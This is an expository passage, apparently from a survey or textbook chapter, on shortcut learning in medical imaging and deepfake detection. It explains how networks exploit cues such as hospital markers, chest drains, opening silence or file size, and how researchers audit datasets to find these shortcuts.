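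The table gives scores on tests without numbers. The columns for training without a remedy come from the experiments on latent target decoding. Repeating them for the other remedy gave similar results.

| Model and dataset | No numbers in training | Numbers, no remedy | Numbers, target decoding | Numbers, feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
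| CLIP, COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

Feature modification helped CLIP, which already had other features to use, but did nothing for VSE++, which had none. Target decoding helped both, probably because it gives the model a second task that it can't solve using the number. But the target comes from a language model that has already learned what sentences mean, so this method adds knowledge that the image-caption pairs did not supply.

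A unique number on every image is an extreme case. The closest web equivalent is a caption that repeats text in the image, such as a product code or book title. The repeated words usually relate to the image's content, and only a third of LAION's captions repeat any words from their images, so a model trained on the whole collection still has to learn what most things look like.

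## Chest X-rays and radiologists' reports

A radiologist who examines a chest X-ray writes a report on it for the doctor treating the patient. Hospitals store the image and the report together, so they have millions of image-text pairs. The reports are a natural signal, like web captions, but they usually describe the image much better because an expert wrote them to do so.

### Two ways to use a report

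One way to use the reports is to have software extract labels from them for ordinary supervised training. The labels in ChestX-ray14, a dataset of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), come from a program that used handwritten rules to find statements that a disease was present. CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 X-rays from Stanford Hospital, covers 14 conditions and has its own labelling program. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues labelled 405 reports from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York by hand, then trained a simple text classifier on them to label the rest. Once the software exists, labelling more reports takes little work, but a model trained on the labels learns only the conditions that the software labels.

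The other way is to train a model to match each X-ray with its report. ConVIRT did this in 2020, using a random sentence from each report, but it still needed some labelled X-rays before it could name a disease. Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022) removed that requirement in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*. Their model, CheXzero, started from OpenAI's CLIP and continued the same kind of contrastive training on 377,110 X-rays from the public MIMIC-CXR collection. They paired each X-ray with the report's "impression", a short summary of the radiologist's main conclusions, instead of a random sentence.

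CheXzero checks an X-ray for a condition by comparing it with two short texts, such as "atelectasis" (partial collapse of the lung) and "no atelectasis". It converts the two similarities into a probability that the condition is present. CLIP normally divides probability among all the classes, which wouldn't work here because a patient can have several conditions at once.

### How close CheXzero came to radiologists

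Tiu and colleagues compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 500 X-rays from Stanford, a hospital whose images it had not been trained on. They scored the answers for five conditions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. CheXzero averaged 0.523 and the radiologists 0.530, a difference well within the margin of error. On another measure, CheXzero was significantly better than the radiologists at recognising an enlarged heart and significantly worse at recognising atelectasis. Its average AUC was 88.9%, compared with 93.1% for the best model trained on CheXpert's labels and 88.1% for ConVIRT with all of those labels.

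This result was impressive for 2022, but it depended on labels. Tiu and colleagues used a separate set of labelled X-rays to choose the training settings, set the probability above which CheXzero reports each condition, and pick the ten versions of the model whose answers they averaged. The best single version scored only 0.473.

In another test, on 39,053 X-rays from Spain, CheXzero reached an AUC of at least 90% on 6 of 57 findings and at least 70% on 38. It beat a network trained on Spanish labels on three of the eight categories compared, but it was much worse at detecting a collapsed lung, with an AUC of 76.6% against the network's 87.3%.

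Later models have extended this approach. *MultiCaRe-Thorax* describes MaCo, which combines matching with filling in hidden parts of the image and can also mark where a finding is. Others take in the report along with the image when they make a diagnosis. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *UniMod*, found that ordinary training on both makes a model rely on the text, which may contain phrases such as "suspected glaucoma", and neglect the image. Their remedy is to train the model to make three predictions, one from the image, one from the text and one from both, and to add up the losses:

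$$L = L_{\text{both}} + L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{text}}$$

The model can no longer reduce the whole loss by reading the text. UniMod detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of 96.6%, over five points better than earlier methods for balancing the image and the report. But its prediction from the report alone reached 96.4%, so the high score is weak evidence of how well the model reads X-rays. CheXzero scored 93.2% for the same condition using only the image, so the two models' scores can't be compared.

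### Recognising the hospital

Zech and colleagues were the first to test whether networks that detect pneumonia in X-rays also work at hospitals whose X-rays they weren't trained on. They used 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The X-rays labelled as showing pneumonia made up 1.2% of those from the NIH, 34.2% from Mount Sinai and 1.0% from Indiana. Zech and colleagues trained one network on the NIH's X-rays, one on Mount Sinai's and one on both, and tested all three networks on patients who were not in the training data. The table gives the AUCs.

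| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 75.0% | 69.5% | 77.3% | 72.5% |
| Mount Sinai | 71.7% | 80.2% | 86.2% | 75.6% |
| Both | 73.3% | 80.5% | 93.1% | 81.5% |

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 93.1% on the mixed data, although it was no better within either hospital than a network trained there alone. An AUC on mixed data includes many comparisons between a patient with pneumonia from Mount Sinai and one without it from the NIH, and a network that recognises the hospital can get these right without using any evidence from the lungs. The network also had the highest score in Indiana, so pooling the data may have helped a little, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise.

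A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the token wouldn't have hidden the hospital, because in a sample of NIH images about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

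A model can score well by detecting only which hospital an X-ray came from. Suppose hospitals A and B each provide 1,000 X-rays, and 800 of those from A and 200 of those from B show pneumonia. A model that answers "pneumonia" for every X-ray from A and "no pneumonia" for every X-ray from B is right 800 times at each hospital, so its accuracy is 80%. If someone selects new X-rays so that 500 of the 1,000 from each hospital show pneumonia, the same model is right 500 times at each, and its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance.

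The AUC of such a model is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t - f}{2}$$

where $t$ is the share of all pneumonia cases that come from the hospital with the higher rate, and $f$ is the share of all other X-rays that come from it. In the example, $t$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.2, so the AUC is also 80%. In Zech and colleagues' full data, Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases and 20% of the other X-rays, which gives about 86%. When they ranked their test images by hospital alone, they measured 86.1%.

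A network can recognise the hospital, but a pneumonia detector doesn't necessarily do so. To test this, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The column for the hospital alone follows from the formula above.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network, same hospitals | Network, Indiana |
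|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 75.8% | 89.9% | 64.1% |
| 9% | 1% | 71.1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 50.0% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 71.1% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 75.8% | 84.9% | 68.3% |

The network trained on equal rates did equally well on new patients from the two training hospitals and on patients in Indiana. As the rates became more unequal, the networks did better on new patients from the training hospitals, which is the usual test, and worse in Indiana.

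Training and using a network within a single hospital does not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' X-rays apart without error in the test. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Zech and colleagues discovered the difference in equipment only when they looked through the images afterwards.

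### Chest drains

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. The drain is visible on later X-rays, and their reports may correctly state that the patient has a pneumothorax.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) it missed were in X-rays without a chest drain. The dataset did not record drains, so the radiologist labelled them in the test images. Of the X-rays with a pneumothorax, 80% showed a drain. The network's AUC was 87% overall, 94% for cases with a drain and 77% for cases without. Its pneumothorax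 predictions were correct 90% of the time when there was a drain and 60% when there wasn't.

A detector would be most useful for patients without a drain, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. The overall score hides the weakness on these patients because most of the test cases had already been treated.

These results don't show how much of the gap comes from the network recognising the drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected cases with drains to be easier for other reasons too, since these cases were more common in the training data and had more accurate labels. Testing the network on the same X-rays with and without the drain would separate these explanations.

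Testing in another hospital might not reveal this shortcut. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a network that relies on the drains could do well at each new site and still fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive untreated.

### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, many research groups trained networks to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They needed images quickly, and often took all the positive cases from one source and all the negative ones from another. This is like the example of the two hospitals above, but with disease rates of 100% and 0%, so a network could get the right answer from anything that distinguished the sources.

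DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this kind of training. Their COVID-positive images were 408 X-rays collected from scientific publications and websites, and their negative images came from ChestX-ray14. The networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. Simpler networks generalised no better.

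The networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on images from elsewhere. The researchers had expected fewer problems with these images, which came from a single region, but the positive X-rays came from several hospitals and the negative ones from a single hospital in an earlier period.

To find out what the networks used to detect COVID-19, the researchers computed which pixels most influenced the answer. These were sometimes in the lungs, but often in the markers for left and right, the edges of the image or the shoulders. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the negative image's odds by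 more, and none lowered the positive image's odds by more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, also raised the odds.

The networks may also have learned something about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained another network to make negative X-rays look positive, and it clouded the lungs, as COVID-19 does, but also changed markers and borders. They warn against treating the half of the performance that remained in Spain as genuine. Both datasets had differences in how patients were positioned, and networks could recognise a patient's sex in both, which would help if more men than women had the disease. CheXzero's success in other hospitals is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts, because the same shortcuts may also work there. A version of CheXzero trained on full reports could predict a patient's sex with an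 AUC of 93.6%.

### Wrong reports and irrelevant correlations

A model trained on reports can fail because the report, or the label taken from it, misdescribes the image. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that don't affect treatment. In a set of X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", just 60% of the images showing worn joints were labelled "abnormal". A network trained on these labels detected worn joints with an AUC of 76%, compared with 98% for metal implants. Reports may also describe a condition without using its name, and Tiu and colleagues point out that CheXzero may then not recognise the name in a prompt.

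A drain or a hospital marker can serve as a shortcut even when every report is accurate, because the patient with a drain does have a pneumothorax and the patients at hospital A do have more pneumonia. Having more radiologists check the labels would correct the labels for worn joints but would not remove the hospital shortcut. Equalising disease rates between the two hospitals would remove that shortcut, but the worn joints would still be mislabelled.

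The two faults can combine. The text classifier that Zech and colleagues used for Mount Sinai counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist explicitly mentioned it as a possibility, while the NIH's labels were stricter. This probably accounts for some of the difference in labelled pneumonia rates (34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH), although Mount Sinai's patients were also sicker, and many were too unstable to go to the radiology department. If so, inconsistent labelling made the hospital a better predictor of the label and strengthened the shortcut.

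DeGrave and colleagues tried to determine whether mismatched labels or irrelevant correlations made the networks do worse outside their own data. The positive labels in the Spanish data came from laboratory tests, so some patients may have had COVID-19 but no sign of it in their lungs. When the researchers counted X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, the networks still did much worse outside their own data. Mismatched labels therefore could not explain the failure, which left irrelevant correlations as the best explanation.

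### Beer and refried beans

In 2024, researchers at Dartmouth Health, a health system in New Hampshire, published a study in which they trained networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the person avoided beer or refried beans, something no X-ray should reveal. They had more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUCs as 73% for beer and 63% for beans.

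The networks could use differences between clinics and X-ray machines, which may correlate with differences in diet. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, removing these differences helped only a little because the networks then relied on other patterns. The networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Some of the patterns may come from the patient rather than the equipment. *RoentMod*, a paper on editing X-rays to find and correct shortcuts, reports that models can estimate age, sex and body size from medical images, and drinking habits vary with all three.

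Zech and colleagues' network achieved an AUC of about 73% for pneumonia when the hospitals had equal rates of the disease. A score at that level is therefore weak evidence that an X-ray contains a medical sign of whatever the network predicts. The Dartmouth researchers add that a network that can learn the year or the clinic doesn't necessarily use this information when trained for another task.

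### Checking a dataset before training

In these studies, researchers found the shortcut after training a network. G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, looks for possible shortcuts in the dataset itself. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool gives two scores to each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the clinic.

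Utility measures how much the attribute $A$ reveals about the label $Y$:

$$I(A; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the two-hospital example, the hospital's utility is 0.28 bits out of a maximum of 1 when the rates are 80% and 20%, and 0 when the rates are equal.

Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. If older patients have more tumours, a network might guess someone's age from the tumour, which wouldn't be evidence of a shortcut. In such cases G-AUDIT trains a separate network on the images for each diagnosis. An attribute is a possible shortcut only if both scores are high, because a network can only benefit from an attribute that it can detect and that is related to the label.

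Drenkow and colleagues applied this to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The original height of a photograph has no medical meaning, but it can indicate the camera or the clinic. All the images were the same size when the networks received them, so the networks must have detected the original height from other traces. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, one of the tool's developers, gives the example of a cancer clinic that often photographs tumours with a ruler to track their growth. A network that has learned to associate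 rulers and good cameras with cancer may fail on a smartphone picture.

The utility scores look small, so Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much a shortcut of that strength could hurt a network's performance. They added an artificial mark to the images, made it agree with the diagnosis about as often as the real attributes do, and trained a network. When they reversed the link between mark and diagnosis in the test images, the AUC fell by about 20 points. This is close to a worst case, since the mark was always visible and real links rarely reverse completely.

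They also audited doctors' notes and intensive care data. In two of three tasks on detecting stigmatising language in the notes, medical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. In the intensive care data, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature.

An expert still has to judge from G-AUDIT's results whether an attribute is a shortcut, because some attributes, such as age, are legitimate clues to many diseases. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that G-AUDIT would have found the chest drains automatically, but it can only score attributes that someone has recorded, and ChestX-ray14 had no record of drains until a radiologist added one.

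Researchers can also audit a dataset by training networks to detect specific shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, a COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists. Three datasets curated by medical professionals did not have these shortcuts. One of the three came from the Spanish source that DeGrave and colleagues had used for their positive cases. DeGrave and colleagues had taken their negative cases from another collection, and a dataset that is sound by itself can acquire a shortcut when it is combined with images from elsewhere.

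### Answering without the image

Many recent systems answer written questions about a scan, and the wording of a question can reveal the answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested several models on 2,297 questions about chest X-rays. Two general-purpose models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B, answered 68.8% and 65.0% correctly, and a smaller medical model, MedGemma-1.5-4B, answered 58.2% correctly. A medical language model that received only the text answered 55.3% correctly.

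Most of the questions were about whether a particular finding was present. On these, the text-only model answered "yes" 92.6% of the time and scored 57.5%, so much of its score probably came from "yes" being the more common answer. A system that used only the image scored 72.2%.

*MIRAGE* (2026) trained a small language model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the benchmark's test questions, the model beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on this benchmark is therefore possible without seeing an X-ray. The result doesn't show that the other models ignored the images, because the small model had practised on questions from the same source. Its explanations were like those of models that had seen the images, so reading them would not have revealed that it hadn't.

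The problem extends beyond chest X-rays. *MedQA-MM* (2026) tested 13 configurations of open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about medical images. Accuracy averaged 62.6% with the full input, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. The researchers then compiled 1,000 questions with fewer giveaways, and accuracy without the image fell to 5.2%. Random guessing would normally do better, so the selection may have favoured questions that these models get wrong without the image.

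*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models on 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians judged to require the image. Most models still scored well above chance when the researchers removed it. The models may have memorized the published answers or chosen the most common diagnosis. GPT-4o scored only 3.4%, mainly because it often refused to answer. The test counted those refusals as failures, although refusing is the right response when the image is missing.

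## Deepfake detection with and without labels

A deepfake is a video, picture or sound recording in which software has replaced or generated someone's face, voice or words. Researchers usually train detectors by supervised learning. They collect real videos, make fakes from them, label each video "real" or "fake", and train a network to predict the label. The labels are easy to produce and almost always correct, because whoever made the fakes knows which ones they are. But the fakes have passed through software that the real videos have not, and a network can learn any trace the software leaves. The COVID-19 detectors had a similar problem, because their positive and negative X-rays came from different sources.

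Unlike the shortcut with web captions, which came from the natural signal, the shortcut here came from the labels. A natural signal, the match between speech and lip movements, helped to avoid it.

### A brief silence

*Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning* (Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues, 2024) describes a shortcut in two widely used datasets, FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M. Fakes with generated sound begin with about 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence, while real videos have faint noise from the start. Both datasets take their real videos from VoxCeleb2, a collection of YouTube clips of celebrities. FakeAVCeleb has 500 real videos and about 19,500 fakes with swapped faces, cloned voices or lips redrawn to fit other speech. AV-Deepfake1M has more than a million videos, and its fakes differ from the originals in only a few words.

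Smeu and colleagues ranked videos by one measurement alone, how long each soundtrack took to rise above a very low volume. This gave an AUC of 98.4% on FakeAVCeleb and 98.2% on AV-Deepfake1M. They could not examine how the fakes were made, but they suspect that the generated sound was slightly shorter than the picture.

They tested whether detectors use the silence by training two existing ones on the original videos, then testing them with and without the silence. RawNet2 uses only the sound, and MDS measures the mismatch between sound and picture. They also tested AVAD, an earlier detector trained only on real videos. The table gives AUCs for distinguishing real videos from those with both fake picture and fake sound.

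| Detector | FakeAVCeleb | FakeAVCeleb, trimmed | AV-Deepfake1M | AV-Deepfake1M, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of silence only | 98.4% | 54.8% | 98.2% | 50.6% |
| MDS | 90.4% | 73.8% | 99.2% | 54.9% |
| RawNet2 | 99.9% | 97.3% | 99.9% | 88.1% |
| AVAD | 95.2% | 95.2% | 52.9% | 52.9% |

MDS was designed to compare sound with picture, but on AV-Deepfake1M almost all its success came from the silence. RawNet2 had learned much more than the silence and was still the best of the four models after trimming. Trimming did not lower AVAD's performance, though AVAD had barely worked on AV-Deepfake1M to begin with.

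### AVH-Align

Smeu and colleagues propose an alternative, AVH-Align, which learns how speech and lip movements fit together in real videos and flags videos in which they don't. It starts from AV-HuBERT, a network trained on videos of people talking to predict hidden parts of the sound and the lip images. AV-HuBERT processes each video twice, once with the picture hidden and once with the sound hidden. For every 1/25 of a second, this gives a list of 1,024 numbers for the sound, $a_i$, and another for the mouth, $v_i$.

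A small network, $\Phi$, then takes one list of each kind and outputs a score for how well they fit. For each moment of sound in a real video, training raises the probability of the correct frame among about 30 neighbouring ones:

$$p(v_i \mid a_i) = \frac{\exp \Phi(a_i, v_i)}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp \Phi(a_i, v_k)}$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of candidate frames, which cover a little over a second. This is a contrastive loss like the one used for matching pictures with sounds, except that the wrong candidates come from the same video as the right one. The speaker, the camera and the room are the same in every candidate, so the network has to use something that changes from moment to moment, such as the shape of the mouth.

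To test a video, AVH-Align reverses the sign of each matching score, so that a poor fit gives a high number, and combines the results:

$$s = \ln \sum_{i} \exp\left(-\Phi(a_i, v_i)\right)$$

The sum gives most weight to the worst mismatch. If all 100 frames of a short video have a matching score of 0, $s$ is ln 100, or 4.6. If one frame scores −10 instead, $s$ rises to 10. This suits AV-Deepfake1M, where a fake may differ from the original for only a fraction of a second. Averaging the scores instead lowered the AUC there from 85.9% to 76.8%, but raised it from 94.6% to 97.4% on FakeAVCeleb, whose fakes are manipulated throughout.

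A supervised detector learns to use the silence because doing so lowers the loss. AVH-Align trains only on real videos, so nothing in training rewards it for connecting fakes with the silence or with any other cue found only in fakes, including undiscovered ones. AVH-Align can still learn a shortcut that exists in real videos, such as the timing traces that compression leaves in both sound and picture.

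AVH-Align may also react to processing it was never trained on. Smeu and colleagues found high mismatch scores in unaltered parts of fake videos, and explain that separating and recombining the sound and picture can shift one against the other. AVH-Align then correctly labels the video as fake, but because of the shift rather than the faked content, and it would also flag a genuine video that someone had edited carelessly.

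To isolate the effect of the labels, Smeu and colleagues trained a supervised version with the same AV-HuBERT features and small network. This comparison also includes videos in which only the sound or only the picture is fake, so its AUCs are not comparable with those in the previous table.

| Detector and training videos | FakeAVCeleb | FakeAVCeleb, trimmed | AV-Deepfake1M | AV-Deepfake1M, trimmed |
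|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVH-Align, real videos only | 94.6% | 94.6% | 85.9% | 83.5% |
| Supervised, FakeAVCeleb | 99.2% | 99.2% | 69.0% | 63.6% |
| Supervised, AV-Deepfake1M | 77.5% | 70.8% | 100.0% | 83.1% |

On AV-Deepfake1M, the supervised version's perfect score fell to about AVH-Align's level once the silence was removed. Its scores for individual frames confirm that it had relied on the silence, since it always marked the first frame as fake and gave the manipulated part a much lower score. On FakeAVCeleb, training with labels from the same dataset gave an advantage that remained after trimming. When each supervised version was tested on the dataset it had not been trained on, AVH-Align did far better, although the real videos it was trained on came from VoxCeleb2, the source of both datasets. On AVLips, which does not use VoxCeleb2, AVH-Align's AUC was 86.3%.

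AVH-Align still relies on some human annotation. It uses a version of AV-HuBERT that was also trained to read lips, which requires transcripts, and someone has to know that the training videos are real.

### Keeping the labels and removing the silence

Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025), in *DeepFake Doctor*, found a way to keep using labels despite the silence, which they confirmed occurs in every type of FakeAVCeleb fake with generated sound. They trained a supervised detector on all but one type of manipulation and tested it on the type left out. The version that sorts fakes by type had an average AUC of 95.2% when trained on runs of consecutive frames, but trimming the silence reduced this to 79.5%. When training clips started at random points in the video, the average was 93.9% before trimming and 93.7% after.

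The difference was greatest for cloned voices added to genuine pictures. Without random starts, the AUC fell from almost 100% to 54% after trimming. With random starts, it fell only from 94% to 93%. Most clips that start at a random point don't include the opening silence, so the detector has to learn something else. L3-Net's random clip positions prevented a timing shortcut in much the same way. But this method only removes cues at the beginning or end of a video, so a trace that runs through the whole fake would remain.

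Testing a detector on trimmed videos shows whether it relies on silence, but not how well it could have done if it had been trained without that cue. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) trained and tested fake-speech detectors on all four combinations of trimmed and untrimmed recordings. They used ASVspoof 2019, a standard audio dataset. Unlike in the videos, the real recordings begin with more silence than the fake ones, a median of 0.77 seconds compared with 0.05.

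They froze WavLM, a speech encoder trained without labels, and trained a small classifier on the output of each of its 12 layers. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real recordings wrongly flagged. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better. When they trimmed only the test recordings, the rate rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. The table shows the fourth layer, where the rise was smallest. In-the-Wild is a separate collection of real and fake recordings of public figures.

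| Training recordings | ASVspoof, untrimmed | ASVspoof, trimmed | In-the-Wild, untrimmed | In-the-Wild, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | 1.5% | 7.8% | 18.3% | 17.6% |
| Trimmed | 5.4% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 15.1% |

Training on trimmed recordings recovered less than two of the 6.3 points, so most of the original performance required the silence. On In-the-Wild, where fakes have longer silence than real recordings, trimming both training and test recordings lowered the error. The improvement is within the margin of error for this layer but clear for several others.

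WavLM's self-supervised training did not stop the classifier from relying on the opening silence. The length of that silence could be estimated about equally well from every layer, and using it helped the classifier predict the labels. Trimming did not remove the cue entirely. After trimming at the standard threshold, Elabid and Arar could still separate the classes using only the remaining silence, with an error rate of 33 to 36%. Stricter thresholds risk cutting off quiet speech.

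### File size

File size, like silence, is an irrelevant difference between the real and fake videos in these datasets. Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026), in *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, divided each video's file size by its length in seconds. Fakes tended to take up more space per second. This number alone gave an AUC of about 91% on the version of AV-Deepfake1M used in a public competition and 86% on FakeAVCeleb, although the FakeAVCeleb test had only 140 videos. Total file size gave AUCs of 70% and 66%.

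On a third dataset, DFDC, file size alone gave 50%, no better than guessing, so fakes are not inherently larger. The size difference in the other two datasets probably comes from how their makers processed the videos, though Astrid and Foteinopoulou could not identify the cause. Simple classifiers trained on size and length in one of those two datasets reached about 85% on the other, so a model that succeeded on a second dataset could still have been relying on this cue.

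They tested no detectors, so they did not show that any detector uses file size. A detector normally receives the decoded images and sound, not the file. But differences in compression could affect both a file's size and its pixels, and image encoders can detect compression settings that people can't see, so a shortcut based on compression is plausible. Testing this would require comparing a detector's performance before and after giving real and fake videos the same compression.

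### Results on videos from the internet

Boldisor, Smeu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating self-supervised representations for audio-visual deepfake detection*, tested how well self-supervised features work across datasets. They trained a linear classifier on the outputs of each of a range of existing encoders, using real and fake labels. The table gives AUCs for classifiers trained on AV-Deepfake1M. The last column shows results on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that circulated online.

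| Features | AV-Deepfake1M | FakeAVCeleb | AVLips | Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, sound | 98.8% | 97.8% | 51.9% | 46.4% |
| AV-HuBERT, sound | 100% | 100% | 57.2% | 48.3% |
| CLIP, whole image | 96.5% | 95.2% | 53.3% | 43.5% |
| AV-HuBERT, lips | 93.7% | 95.5% | 90.5% | 67.7% |
| BRAVEn, lips | 93.0% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 76.0% |

The fakes in AVLips have genuine audio, so audio features can't reveal them. The best features on that dataset came from applying encoders that had learned to relate lips to speech to images of the lips. Features from one of these encoders, BRAVEn, also generalized well to two other research datasets. No set of features did well on the internet videos.

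The first row shows that a test on a second dataset can be misleading. A classifier trained on the output of an encoder with random weights, which has learned nothing about speech, still reached an AUC of 97.8% on FakeAVCeleb. Boldisor and colleagues attribute this to spurious cues such as the silence. When they instead used random features for sound and picture in AVH-Align's matching task, the AUC fell to 50%.

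With trained AV-HuBERT features, the matching task reached 87.3% on AV-Deepfake1M and 96.3% on FakeAVCeleb. Supervised classifiers, each trained on one dataset and tested on the other, reached 97.2% and 100% respectively. Boldisor and colleagues conclude that labels still work better. But for this comparison they did not trim the silence, which is present in both datasets, so the advantage of labels may be smaller than it looks.

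They also checked which parts of a video the classifiers relied on. Most classifiers gave their highest scores to the altered moments in AV-Deepfake1M, although they were trained only on labels for whole videos. Classifiers that used sound also responded to the opening silence. With CLIP's features, the most influential areas were on the face rather than in the background, often on the forehead, while people asked to click on visible flaws chose the eyes and lips. These results rule out some shortcuts, but the classifiers could still be relying on a faint trace of processing on the face.

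Boldisor and colleagues attribute the poor results on internet videos to the difficulty of the videos, since most of the features captured meaningful evidence. Even a classifier trained on Deepfake-Eval-2024 reached at most 75.5% on new videos from the same collection. Consistent with this, BRAVEn did no better after training on these videos (75.5%) than after training on AV-Deepfake1M (76.0%).

It doesn't fit CLIP's features, whose AUC rose from 43.5% to 73.9% with training on the internet videos, so the difference between the datasets mattered a great deal for them. A low score within the collection could also mean that the collection has too few examples to learn from, since it has only 45 hours of video before filtering. The test included just 70 real clips, so small differences between these scores mean little.

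### Singing and better lip-syncing

Even a detector without shortcuts fails when its natural signal stops distinguishing real videos from fake ones. *From Talking to Singing* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used one video generator to make 500 talking and 500 singing fakes of the same people. AVH-Align's AUC was 88.0% for talking and 42.4% for singing. An AUC below 50% means that it tended to rate real singers as more likely to be fake than the fake ones. Singing stretches syllables and often comes with instruments, so the relationship between sound and lips differs from the one AVH-Align learned.

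Retraining AVH-Align on 1,500 real singing videos raised its AUC on a larger set of singing fakes from 37.4% to 63.5%. But its AUC on AVLips, which contains talking videos, fell from 84.5% to 52.6%. Training on real videos avoids cues peculiar to the fakes, but it makes the detector depend on which real videos it learned from.

The opposite problem is a fake whose speech and lips match. *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (Zong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that lip-syncing tools are trained to remove the mismatch that such detectors look for. The paper's own detector, which uses labels, compares speech and mouth movements frame by frame to find smaller inconsistencies. It caught 93 to 95% of fakes from a tool it had been trained on, but 83% of those from a newer tool that was not in its training data. Recent video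 generators don't need a separate lip-syncing step. *Omni-Judge* (2026) describes how Sora 2 and Veo 3 produce the picture and synchronised dialogue together.

Detectors can add other evidence without collecting labelled fakes. *SAVe* (Shahzad, Hashmi and colleagues, 2026) combines a component based on AVH-Align with three networks that look for visual flaws. To train these networks, a program blends two altered copies of the same real frame, which leaves marks like those of a pasted face. The network trained on whole faces reached an AUC of 98% on face swaps in FakeAVCeleb, but 46% on cloned voices over genuine pictures, because those videos have no visual flaws to find.

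## Robots and cars that learn from their own recordings

A robot or driverless car affects what its sensors record next by moving, whereas a deepfake detector has no effect on the videos it scores. Engineers can therefore test a model's predictions against what happens next, which is impossible with a fixed collection of videos. But a model trained only on recordings of someone else's actions may fail as soon as it takes control, because its own actions change its input.

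### A laser that trains a camera

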